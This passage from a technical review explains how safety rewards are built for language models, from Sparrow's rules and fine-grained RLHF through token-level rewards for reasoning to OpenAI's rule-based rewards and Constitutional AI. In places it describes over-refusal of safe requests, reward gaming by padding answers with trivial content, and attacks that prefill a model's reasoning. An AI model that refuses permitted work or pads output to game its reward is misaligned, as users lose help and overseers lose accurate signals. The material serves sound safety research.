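Part of that lead may not come from the rules. The classifier given the rules answered yes or no in words, which draws on what the language model had already learned, while the general classifier used a newly added output layer. The test set also had only about 160 conversations, and a conversation counted as harmful only if it broke a listed rule, which favors a classifier given the list.

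At least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted the general rule (about 3%) contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving dangerous or misleading information. The people who found these harms had the specific rules in front of them. A developer can catch such harms and keep the more reliable labels from narrow questions by using a catch-all question alongside them, as Sparrow's rule set does, but the catch-all's own labels will be less reliable.

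### Scoring parts of a response

Sparrow's rules divide a judgement by subject. Fine-grained RLHF also divides it by position in the text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, give each token $a_t$ the reward

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

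There are $K$ error types, each with its own reward model $R_k$ and weight $w_k$. For error type $k$, the method cuts the response into $L_k$ segments, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so the method gives each segment's score as soon as the segment ends. The remaining term is the usual KL penalty, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far.

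A developer can vary the number of error types and the length of text that each score covers. Ordinary RLHF uses one error type and gives the whole response a single score.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The answer begins with a false sentence, that boiling takes longer there, and continues with a true one, that water boils at a lower temperature. The false sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the error, for a total of −0.2. The true sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being correct, plus 0.3 at the end because the answer is complete. A single preference score for the whole answer is −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

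Their first experiment used one error type, toxicity, and varied only the length of text scored. GPT-2, an early language model, continued web prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of online texts that people had rated for toxicity. One version of the model received a single reward for the whole continuation, while another received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score.

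| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One score per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the worst score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts and three training runs. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Sentence rewards cut toxicity by more than half from its starting level and barely affected fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training.

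The two versions used different KL penalty weights, 0.3 for whole-response rewards and 0.1 for sentence rewards. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both and picked ones that gave similar fluency. They found that a higher weight improves fluency but leaves more toxicity, so some of the gap in toxicity probably comes from the whole-response model's higher weight. But that model was less fluent even with the higher weight, and lowering it would presumably have made its fluency worse.

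A more serious limitation is that Perspective scores were used both as the reward and to measure the result, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

### Why the sentence rewards add up to the same total

It might seem that the sentence rewards taught the model a stricter standard. They did not. Write $q_j$ for the toxicity score of the first $j$ sentences and $q_0$ for the score before the first sentence. The reward for sentence $j$ is $q_{j-1}-q_j$. In the sum over a response with $L$ sentences, every score except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

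$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}(q_{j-1}-q_j)=q_0-q_L$$

The whole-response reward is $1-q_L$. The two totals differ by $1-q_0$, which does not depend on what the model writes. As long as later rewards are not discounted, both schemes rank all responses to a prompt in the same order, and a perfectly trained model would behave the same under either.

As an invented example, suppose the toxicity score starts at 0 and is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.50 after three successive sentences.

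| Sentence | Score so far | Sentence reward | Sum of rewards from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmless | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 2, an insult | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| 3, harmless | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The sentence rewards add up to −0.50, and the whole-response reward is 0.50, which is 1 higher. But under the whole-response scheme, every token leads to the same final reward, whether it is in the insult or in the harmless third sentence. With sentence rewards, the large penalty comes right where the insult ends, and the third sentence is not penalized for it.

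PPO estimates each token's effect on the reward by comparing the actual rewards with the predictions of a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward still to come after each token. A perfect value model would predict a lower final reward as soon as the insult appeared, so the adjustment to each token would be the same whether rewards came after each sentence or only at the end. In practice, the value model, here a smaller version of GPT-2, has to learn how toxic text affects the final reward. Sentence rewards supply that information directly, which is consistent with the faster learning that Wu and colleagues observed. They also suggest that the gain comes from locating the toxic content.

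The actual training run departed slightly from the identity because PPO gave less weight to rewards that arrived long after a token. A reward 20 tokens later counted for about 36% of its full weight under the setting for sentence rewards, compared with 82% under the setting for whole-response rewards. The steeper reduction suits sentence rewards because they arrive close to the words they apply to.

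Locating a fault in a response does not correct an inaccurate toxicity score. In the example, the harmless third sentence earned a reward because it diluted the insult. A whole-response reward would favour the same padding, since it depends on the same final score. Scoring each sentence also won't help if the toxicity classifier misses a type of insult altogether.

Others have since used the same construction for general preferences. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) calculates each sentence's reward by subtracting a model's score at the start of the sentence from its score at the end. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this method beat by an average of 2.7% a model that scored whole responses.

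### Three kinds of error in long answers

The other experiment by Wu and colleagues varied both the error type and the length of text scored. It measured the quality of answers to factual questions and included no harmful requests, so it bears on safety only indirectly. But it shows what happens when one model is trained on several learned scores at once.

The model, T5-large, answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in part of a sentence; wrong or unverifiable facts in a whole sentence; and missing information in the whole answer. The researchers chose these units of text after having two people annotate 300 answers. The annotators seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed on 83% of part-sentences when judging relevance, 92% of sentences when judging facts and 85% of answers when judging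 completeness. These raw percentages include agreement by chance, so they aren't comparable with Sparrow's 0.53.

Detailed marking and ordinary preferences both took about six minutes per question, because comparing four long answers is also slow.

Each error type had its own reward model. The relevance model classified 69.6% of part-sentences correctly, and the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The completeness model chose the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

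Only the last two figures come from the same kind of task. The factual model's 77.8% is also less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the sentences in its training data had no factual error. If the test data were similar, always answering "no error" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Still, the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% suggests that people's overall preferences were harder to predict than a narrower judgement about the same sort of answer.

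In human evaluation, the model trained on all three rewards made fewer errors of every type than one trained on overall preferences. Its advantage in overall quality was smaller. Annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Removing one reward at a time showed how much each had limited the others. In the table, the relevance and fact columns give the share of text that the reward models judged free of that type of error. The completeness column gives a score with no fixed scale.

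| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, so its answers were very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factual reward, it answered briefly and directly, but it ignored the passages and made things up. Its answers became less factual than before training. Dropping the completeness reward did less damage, perhaps because the factual reward also encouraged the model to use the passages.

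The three rewards conflicted even when used together. Relevance rose for about 250 training steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Small changes in the weights had large effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 to 75 and lowered the share of sentences judged factually sound from 86% to 76%. A developer who adjusts one rule in a safety reward should probably expect similar side effects on the others.

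Unlike the toxicity rewards, which telescope, these rewards grow with the number of part-sentences that pass the relevance check. Each one adds a fixed amount, so ten add twice as much as five. Dividing a response into smaller pieces and judging each separately can therefore change what the model is trained to do, including how much it writes.

### Later safety rewards for parts of a response

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so safety rewards can treat the reasoning and the answer separately. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tested whether this separation helps. On harmful prompts, they reward a model for considering harmful ideas in its reasoning and for then giving a safe answer. They argue that exploring the dangerous reading of a request makes a model better at telling dangerous requests from innocent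 ones.

A moderation classifier scores the reasoning for harm, with the reward capped at 0.3, and scores the answer for safety. Adding the two scores loses information. For example, a response with harmless reasoning (0) and a completely safe answer (1.0) has the same total, 1.0, as one with harmful reasoning (0.3) and a less safe answer (0.7), so the algorithm treats them the same. Kim and Kumar instead apply the reasoning score only to the reasoning tokens and the answer score only to the answer tokens. Training can then encourage the second response's reasoning while discouraging its answer.

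They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each scheme, using the same starting model, data and reward models. Their main score combines how well a model resists attacks with how readily it answers harmless prompts, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reward | Combined score | Safety when an attacker writes the start of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 0.892 | 0.869 |
| Reasoning and answer scores added together | 0.910 | 0.894 |
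| Separate scores for reasoning and answer tokens | 0.930 | 0.901 |

This is direct evidence for local rewards in safety training, but the differences are small. Each row describes one model, averaged from the weights of four runs, so the spread between runs is unknown. The task also favoured separate scores because it asked for opposite behaviour in the two parts of the response. If a developer wants the reasoning and the answer to be equally harmless, a single score would presumably be a clearer training signal than it was here.

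Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, want the reasoning to be safe as well. A language model checks each sentence of the reasoning on a harmful prompt, looking for one that recognises the harm and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or change course. If the earliest such sentence has $k^\star$ sentences before it, and the reasoning has $N$ sentences in total, the reward is

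$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\Big(1-\frac{k^\star}{N}\Big)+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety scores between 0 and 1. If no sentence qualifies, the reasoning half earns nothing. The judging happens sentence by sentence, but the result is one number that applies equally to every token. The formula also leaves room for padding. Recognising the harm in the third sentence of ten gives a factor of 0.8, and adding ten more sentences afterwards raises it to 0.9.

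The researchers compared this reward with one based only on the final answer, again by writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. The share of responses with safety-aware reasoning rose from 57.8% with the final-answer reward to 75.1% with this one, while the share of safe answers fell slightly, from 99.4% to 97.4%. When they rewarded early recognition alone, only 93.3% of answers were safe, so rewarding recognition of harm does not replace rewarding safe answers.

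Kim and Kumar reward harmful reasoning and Zhou and colleagues penalise it, yet both report improvements over rewarding the answer alone. They measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other. But rewarding part of a response requires someone to decide what that part should look like, and there is no consensus on this for reasoning. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, penalises unsafe reasoning less than an unsafe answer. Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer gets −0.4, while an unsafe answer gets −1.

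One reason to examine a model's reasoning is that its answer alone can be misleading. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark with harm labels for individual reasoning steps, describes seven questions on which two models' answers received different safety verdicts. On two of these questions, the model with the safer verdict had the larger share of harmful steps, in one case 62.5% against 41.7%. Two cases show only that this can happen, not how often it does. The detectors tested on the benchmark did better when similar harm labels were merged, which is a reason for caution about very detailed labels.

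Labeling is the main difficulty below the sentence level. People rarely mark the same words, as the question-answering experiment showed, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that token labels for harm are expensive and inherently subjective because harm often depends on distant context. For example, a list of chemicals may be harmless until a later sentence explains how to combine them.

One solution is to derive token labels from labels for whole responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does this to train a guard model, which watches another model's output and can interrupt it:

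1. For each token of a response, a language model writes several continuations from that point.
2. A safety classifier judges the completed responses. The token is a candidate if the share of unsafe ones passes a threshold, set at 85%.
3. Another language model verifies the candidate, since a model may drift into harmful text even after a harmless word.
4. The first token that passes becomes the boundary. It and everything after it take the label of the whole response.

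These labels mark where the harm begins but not where it ends. They are enough for deciding when to interrupt, but a training reward based on them would penalise any harmless text after the boundary. According to *NExT-Guard*, which proposes a rival method, a guard trained on them also reacts too strongly to individual words. Pandit and colleagues made a similar criticism of the Safe RLHF cost model, so finer labels don't guarantee that a model will avoid this problem.

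*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) uses no harm labels for tokens. It adapts direct preference optimisation to penalise only the high-risk tokens in the response that raters rejected. It calculates risk from how far each token's probability has moved from its value in a frozen copy of the model. This score measures a change in the model, so a person checking it would still have to work out whether the token had anything to do with harm.

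Factual errors are easier to locate, and work on them better shows what token-level rewards can do. *BALTO* (2026) checks each claim in a response against a reference document. If a response says that revenue fell by 11.4% and the figure is wrong, it penalizes the tokens of "11.4%" but not the rest of the sentence. *FARCA* (2026) points out that the verdicts from such checks are uncertain, so a precisely placed penalty may be based on a mistaken verdict. It therefore treats the reliability of the verdict and the placement of the penalty as separate problems.

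Combining verdicts on individual claims into one score can also reward padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, describes a simple reward that penalises the proportion of claims that are false. A model can improve its score by adding true but unimportant claims without correcting the error. If one of five claims is false, adding five trivial true ones lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%. A safety reward based on the proportion of harmful sentences would have the same problem. Baichuan's developers group similar claims and weight them by importance, which reduces the benefit of padding but gives reviewers another set of weights to check.

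Local rewards can also fail. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways of rewarding intermediate steps, including separate rewards for reasoning and answer tokens, which worked for Kim and Kumar. None helped, across three model sizes and two datasets. The tasks were logic and linear algebra, where a useful reward for a step differed from one kind of problem to the next. Local rewards may work better for safety when the question is as simple as whether a sentence contains an insult. When a request becomes dangerous only over several steps, deciding which step to penalize could be just as hard.

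## How rule-based rewards are built from a written policy

Glaese and colleagues needed thousands of human-rated conversations to train Sparrow's rule classifier. A language model that follows instructions well can judge whether a response follows a rule without being trained for it, and Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built rule-based rewards on this ability. They labelled only 518 responses by hand. But their method needs a written policy detailed enough to break into yes-or-no questions. They assume that the people responsible have already agreed on one, though reaching that agreement may be the hardest part.

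OpenAI had used a simpler version for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using a copy of GPT-4 to classify each response by picking the best description from a multiple-choice list. The options might be a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content and a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and answering prompts known to be safe. The sample list in the report has eighteen options, partly because each option combines judgements about whether the response refuses, gives reasons and contains harmful content. Every extra yes-or-no trait can double the number of combinations. Mu and colleagues ask about each trait separately, so a new trait adds only one question.

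### From a request to a response type

The written policy consists of a content policy, which sorts requests by subject and by what the user wants, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category one of three response types. A hard refusal contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for users who may be in distress, acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, but declines to provide anything dangerous. Compliance is a full and helpful answer.

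The example policy has nine categories in four areas:

| Content area | Requests to answer | Requests to refuse | Refusal type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Classifying or translating a text | Illegal sexual content | Hard |
| Hate speech | Explaining the history of a slur | Hateful content about a nationality | Hard |
| Criminal advice | Summarising a news report about a crime | Writing malware | Hard |
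| Self-harm | Fiction or neutral discussion | Expressing a wish to self-harm; asking for methods | Soft |

The requests that the model should answer are there to limit over-refusal. Many of them use the same words as forbidden requests, so a model that reacts to alarming words will wrongly refuse them.

The response type determines which rules apply, so a response to a misclassified prompt is graded by the wrong rules. An automated process that depends on a moderation model labels each training prompt with a response type. When people labelled the same prompts, they agreed with 85% of the labels for compliance, 90% of those for hard refusal and 96% of those for soft refusal. If a safe request is labelled for hard refusal, training will reward the model for refusing it, even if the grader judges the response accurately.

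### Propositions and their roles

Mu and colleagues use 21 propositions. Some concern content, such as whether the response contains disallowed material or fully answers the request. Many concern manner, such as whether the response insults the user, refers to itself as "we", claims to have human emotions or cites a safety policy. The same proposition can count in favor of one type of response and against another.

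| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | Feature only |
| States inability to comply | Required | Desired | Feature only |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | Feature only |
| Responds to part of the request | Feature only | Required | Feature only |
| Fully answers the request | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
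| Judges the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Feature only |
| Refers to a safety policy | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

A feature is any number that the reward can use as an input. "Feature only" means that the written policy treats the proposition as neither good nor bad for that response type, but the grader still checks whether it is true, and the result can affect the reward. For example, an apology in reply to a harmless question isn't wrong in itself, but it often comes with a refusal, so it may help to identify one.

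### How the grader answers

The grader gets a separate prompt for each proposition. Each prompt describes the relevant policy, gives a few worked examples (making it "few-shot") and instructs the grader to output only "yes" or "no". The method then uses the probabilities that the grader gives to those two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. For example, a borderline insult might get 0.6 and an obvious one 0.99, even though the grader would answer "yes" to both.

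Asking a model for a numerical score can give coarse results. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3 70B to score, from 0 to 1, how well a response followed a rule. The model mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1, so they switched to using its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

They then had trouble with irrelevant rules, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. They solved this by subtracting the probability of "no" from that of "yes". In an invented example, an irrelevant rule gets 0.10 for "yes" and 0.06 for "no", and other words get the rest of the probability. The difference is only 0.04, even though "yes" has 63% of the two words' combined probability. Mu and colleagues should have this problem less often, because the response type determines which questions the grader gets.

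"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" says that language models are more accurate when asked a single specific question than when asked to rate a response against a whole policy. The paper gives no figures for this, but the claim fits the Sparrow experiment, in which a classifier given individual rules did better than one trained on a general harm label.

Mu and colleagues used the 518 hand-labelled responses, which they call the Gold set, to improve the grader's prompts. The set contains 268 responses to requests that the model should answer, 132 to requests for hard refusal and 118 to requests for soft refusal. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each response, ran the grader on the same responses, studied its mistakes and rewrote the prompts by hand, often several times. They did not train the grader itself. OpenAI published the labels in *Safety RBR Gold Dataset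 and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), so anyone can inspect and dispute them.

The grader Mu and colleagues chose was a large model fine-tuned only on examples of helpful conversation. It labelled disallowed content more precisely than the alternatives, with fewer false alarms. A model trained to be cautious might well be a worse grader if it treats any mention of a dangerous subject as harmful.

### Five classes of response

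Mu and colleagues also group the propositions into five classes, which are the same for every response type:

1. *Ideal* responses have the desired behaviour and no faults.
2. Responses of *minimum acceptable style* behave correctly but have some stylistic flaw.
3. *Unacceptable* responses behave wrongly but are coherent and contain nothing disallowed.
4. *Illogical* responses do not follow from the conversation.
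5. *Disallowed* responses contain forbidden content somewhere.

The method calculates each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the five results so that they add up to 1. These class probabilities become five more features. A hard refusal has 15 proposition features, which brings its total to 20. The totals for a soft refusal and compliance are 23 and 18.

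The classes are optional, but multiplying the grader's probabilities gives a score that is high only when the response meets every requirement. A weighted sum of separate answers lacks this property. Suppose an ideal hard refusal needs only an apology, a statement of inability and no extra material, and the grader assigns these probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. The product is 0.81. If the apology is missing and its probability drops to 0.10, the product falls to 0.09, while the average of the three falls only from 0.93 to 0.65.

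### Synthetic responses of known rank

The reward still needs a weight for each feature. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues need responses whose correct order they already know, so they have a model write good and bad ones. For each hard-refusal prompt, the model writes one perfect refusal, two faulty replies and one reply that contains the disallowed content. The faults come at random from a list that includes judgmental language and illogical changes of subject.

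A helpful-only model writes each response. The grader, the moderation model and other filters then check that the response has the intended traits, and the model writes another if it doesn't. Mu and colleagues generated four responses this way for each of about 6,700 prompts, nearly 27,000 in total. The ideal responses also serve as examples for fine-tuning the chatbot before reinforcement learning.

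No person has to rank the responses, because their order follows from the instructions that produced them. However, if the grader fails to recognise a judgmental refusal, the filters in the checking step will probably reject it, so the remaining responses are ones that the grader tends to judge correctly. Responses that a chatbot writes during training are not filtered this way.

### Fitting the weights

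The total reward is the weighted sum given earlier, with the class probabilities now among the features $\phi_i$:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The sum over the $N$ weighted features is the rule-based reward.

The weights come from pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one response, $y_a$, ranks above the other, $y_b$. Fitting minimises the average of a hinge loss over all such pairs:

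$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

If the better response leads by at least one point, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the weights. If the lead is smaller, or the worse response is ahead, the loss grows with the shortfall.

The loss uses the total reward, so the weights compensate for the faults of one reward model. Where that model already scores the better response much higher, the rules need to add little. If it gives much higher scores to detailed answers to dangerous questions, the weight on disallowed content has to be large enough to offset the difference. A developer who replaces the reward model should therefore fit the weights again, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

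Mu and colleagues also penalise large weights, using the strongest penalty that did not increase ranking mistakes on test data. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, is for the rules to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the ordinary reward model can still influence matters such as writing style.

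### A worked example

A user asks for malware, which calls for a hard refusal. The four synthetic responses are a good refusal, a refusal that calls the user a criminal, a reply that changes the subject to pizza, and a reply with working code. The scores, probabilities and weights below are invented, and the example uses four features instead of 20.

The weights are +1 for an apology, −1.5 for judgmental language, −0.5 for an illogical reply and −3 for disallowed content.

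| Response | Helpful-only score | Apology | Judgmental | Illogical | Disallowed | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.90 | 1.10 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Illogical reply | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Harmful answer | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −3.00 | −1.20 |

Before fitting, every weight is zero and only the helpful-only score counts. The harmful answer scores highest and the good refusal lowest, so training on this score would teach the model to write malware. This example exaggerates a real problem. The helpful-only reward model that Mu and colleagues used did not separate perfect refusals, poor refusals and disallowed answers.

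The correct order puts the good refusal first and the harmful answer last. The other two replies count as equally bad, which leaves five pairs with a clear winner. With all the weights at zero, the loss for the good refusal and the harmful answer is $1+1.8-0.2=2.6$, and the average over the five pairs is 1.96. With the weights above, the better response leads by more than one point in every pair, so the loss is zero. (Real weights have to suit thousands of prompts at once, and some losses will remain.)

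Suppose a fifth response apologises and then supplies the code anyway, and its helpful-only score is also 1.8. Its total is −0.30, 0.9 higher than the total for the same code without an apology. Moving some of the weight from the apology to the "ideal" class feature would reduce this bonus, because a response containing malware has almost no chance of being ideal.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, using only the classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. If the grader is certain of each class, the good refusal in the example would score 1.2 in total, but the harmful answer would still score 0.8, ahead of both faulty replies. Multiplying the weights by ten would correct the order, but the gap between the best and worst responses would then be 18.4 points, so large that the helpful-only scores would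 hardly matter. In their training runs, hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones.

### Checking the reward before training

A developer can test the finished reward on held-out synthetic responses before starting reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues calculated the share of comparisons including an ideal response in which a flawed response scored higher. They repeated this with graders of four sizes, the smallest of which took about 0.001% as much computation to train as the largest, which is comparable in size to GPT-4.

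| Grader | Hard refusal: errors | Soft refusal: errors | Compliance: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 5.18% | 23.23% | 32.67% |
| Small | 0.85% | 3.54% | 17.33% |
| Medium | 0.57% | 1.01% | 5.43% |
| Large | 0.28% | 0.51% | 1.52% |

Compliance is the hardest type for every grader, perhaps because judging whether an answer is complete and accurate requires more knowledge than spotting an apology. The smallest grader does surprisingly well on hard refusals, given that it answered the individual questions correctly less than half the time. Fitting can still use a grader that is consistently wrong, for example by giving a negative weight to a feature that should have a positive one. The helpful-only score also contributes to the ranking.

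About 300 prompts per category, far fewer than Mu and colleagues used, were enough to reach a low error rate because there are only around 20 weights to fit. However, the error rates were measured on responses that had passed the grader's own checks, so they probably understate how often the reward will misjudge a chatbot's responses during training.

### The contrast with Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a two-stage method from Anthropic, also replaces human safety labels with a language model's judgements, but uses them to make training data for a reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles, most of them general. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

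In the first stage, a helpful-only model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both responses and a randomly chosen principle, and its probabilities for choosing each response become the label for that comparison. Bai and colleagues mix 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture and use that reward model for reinforcement learning.

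Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the model. This is less of a problem if the aim is only to make a chatbot broadly harmless. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Human judges found it almost as harmless as a model trained with a longer list of principles. But more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms, and Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

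Specific rules matter more when a developer wants a particular kind of response. Bai and colleagues wanted their chatbot to explain its objections to a harmful request, because earlier models had become evasive. Mu and colleagues wanted hard refusals to be brief and to avoid citing a policy. Either method could in principle aim for either style. OpenAI later moved away from fixed refusals, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) also reward safe alternatives in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A developer using propositions can make a change like this by editing specific lines, whereas it is harder to predict how rewording a general principle will affect the labels.

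The two methods also differ in how much work a rule change requires. When over-trained models became too harsh with users, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help. Their method needs new comparisons and a new reward model when principles change, while rule-based rewards need a grader prompt for each new proposition, some hand-labelled responses to test it and another round of fitting. With rule-based rewards, the chatbot still has to go through reinforcement learning again before its behaviour changes, so OpenAI's statement that developers can update the rules "without the need for extensive retraining" is true only of the reward.

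### Why the grader's answers go straight into the reward

Mu and colleagues could have used their grader to label comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, and trained a reward model on them, but they argue that this step can lose instructions. A reward model learns a rule only if the training data contains enough examples of people or models applying it, in suitable proportions. Their model that refused every harmless request failed for this reason. A grader does not depend on that balance. If the chatbot refuses a safe request during training, the grader can detect the refusal and immediately lower the score.

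Corrections also take effect sooner, because a better grader prompt changes the score of every response from then on. Giving raters better instructions doesn't change the labels already collected, so the developers may have to discard them or collect new ones.

A reward model can also become outdated during training. It learns from responses the chatbot wrote at the start, and the chatbot's later responses look less and less like those examples. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether direct scoring helps. They trained one model with a reward model built from a language model's preferences, and another with scores taken directly from a language model of the same size. On a summarisation task, people preferred the directly scored model's output 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids both the outdated reward model and the loss of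 information when a reward model learns from labels. The experiment did not separate these two causes or involve safety.

Mu and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for safety, although they had the data for it. Their synthetic responses already form a balanced set of ranked comparisons, and training a reward model on these would have shown how much the extra step loses. Their trained models over-refused less than models trained on human safety data, but the two approaches also differed in who made the judgements and how balanced the data was.

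Direct scoring takes more computation during training because the grader has to answer 13 to 18 questions about each response, depending on the response type, whereas a reward model processes each response once. Lee and colleagues used their smallest model for direct scoring to save computation. Developers of rule-based rewards are less able to use a small grader, because the medium grader already made more than three times as many ranking errors as the large one on requests that the chatbot should answer.

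## What training with rule-based rewards achieved

In Mu and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot trained with rule-based rewards refused far fewer safe requests than one trained on human safety data, but it also gave more unsafe answers on every safety measure they reported. OpenAI calls the safety of the two approaches "comparable", which understates this difference.

*Rule Based Rewards for Fine-Grained LLM Safety* (2024) was an early version of the work, presented at a workshop. The full paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The models trained for this work are now several generations old.

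### Three models

The main comparison involves three large models. The helpful-only model learned from helpful conversations, with no safety data at any stage.

For the human-data model, annotators with months of practice on similar prompts rated four responses to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also supplied an ideal response to each prompt. That comes to more than 20,000 ratings. (The results below are for the second human-data model, since the first refused everything.)

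The rule-based model trained on the same prompts. Before reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate synthetic ideal responses instead of human-written ones. During reinforcement learning, its reward was the helpful-only score plus a score from the rules.

For the human evaluation, members of the research team read one response from each model to each prompt, in random order and with the models' names hidden. They judged that 283 prompts called for an answer and 70 for a hard refusal. The prompts came from XSTest, a public set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, and from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where a moderation model had flagged requests as potentially unsafe. The automatic tests used 1,338 internal prompts, 198 from XSTest, and 790 from WildChat.

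| Test (all figures in %) | Helpful-only | Human data | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: safe responses | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Human evaluation: safe requests not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
| Human evaluation: F1 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Internal prompts: safe responses | 87.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Internal prompts: safe requests not refused | 97.8 | 84.4 | 95.0 |
| Internal prompts: F1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
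| XSTest: not refused, judged by GPT-4 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| WildChat: safe, judged by the grader | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| WildChat: safe, judged by the moderation model | 73.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| WildChat: safe, judged by Llama Guard 2 | 85.7 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures above it, so a low value for either pulls it down.

### Reading the F1 scores

Oddly, the helpful-only model, which had no safety training, had a higher F1 score in the human evaluation than the human-data model, which gave no unsafe responses.

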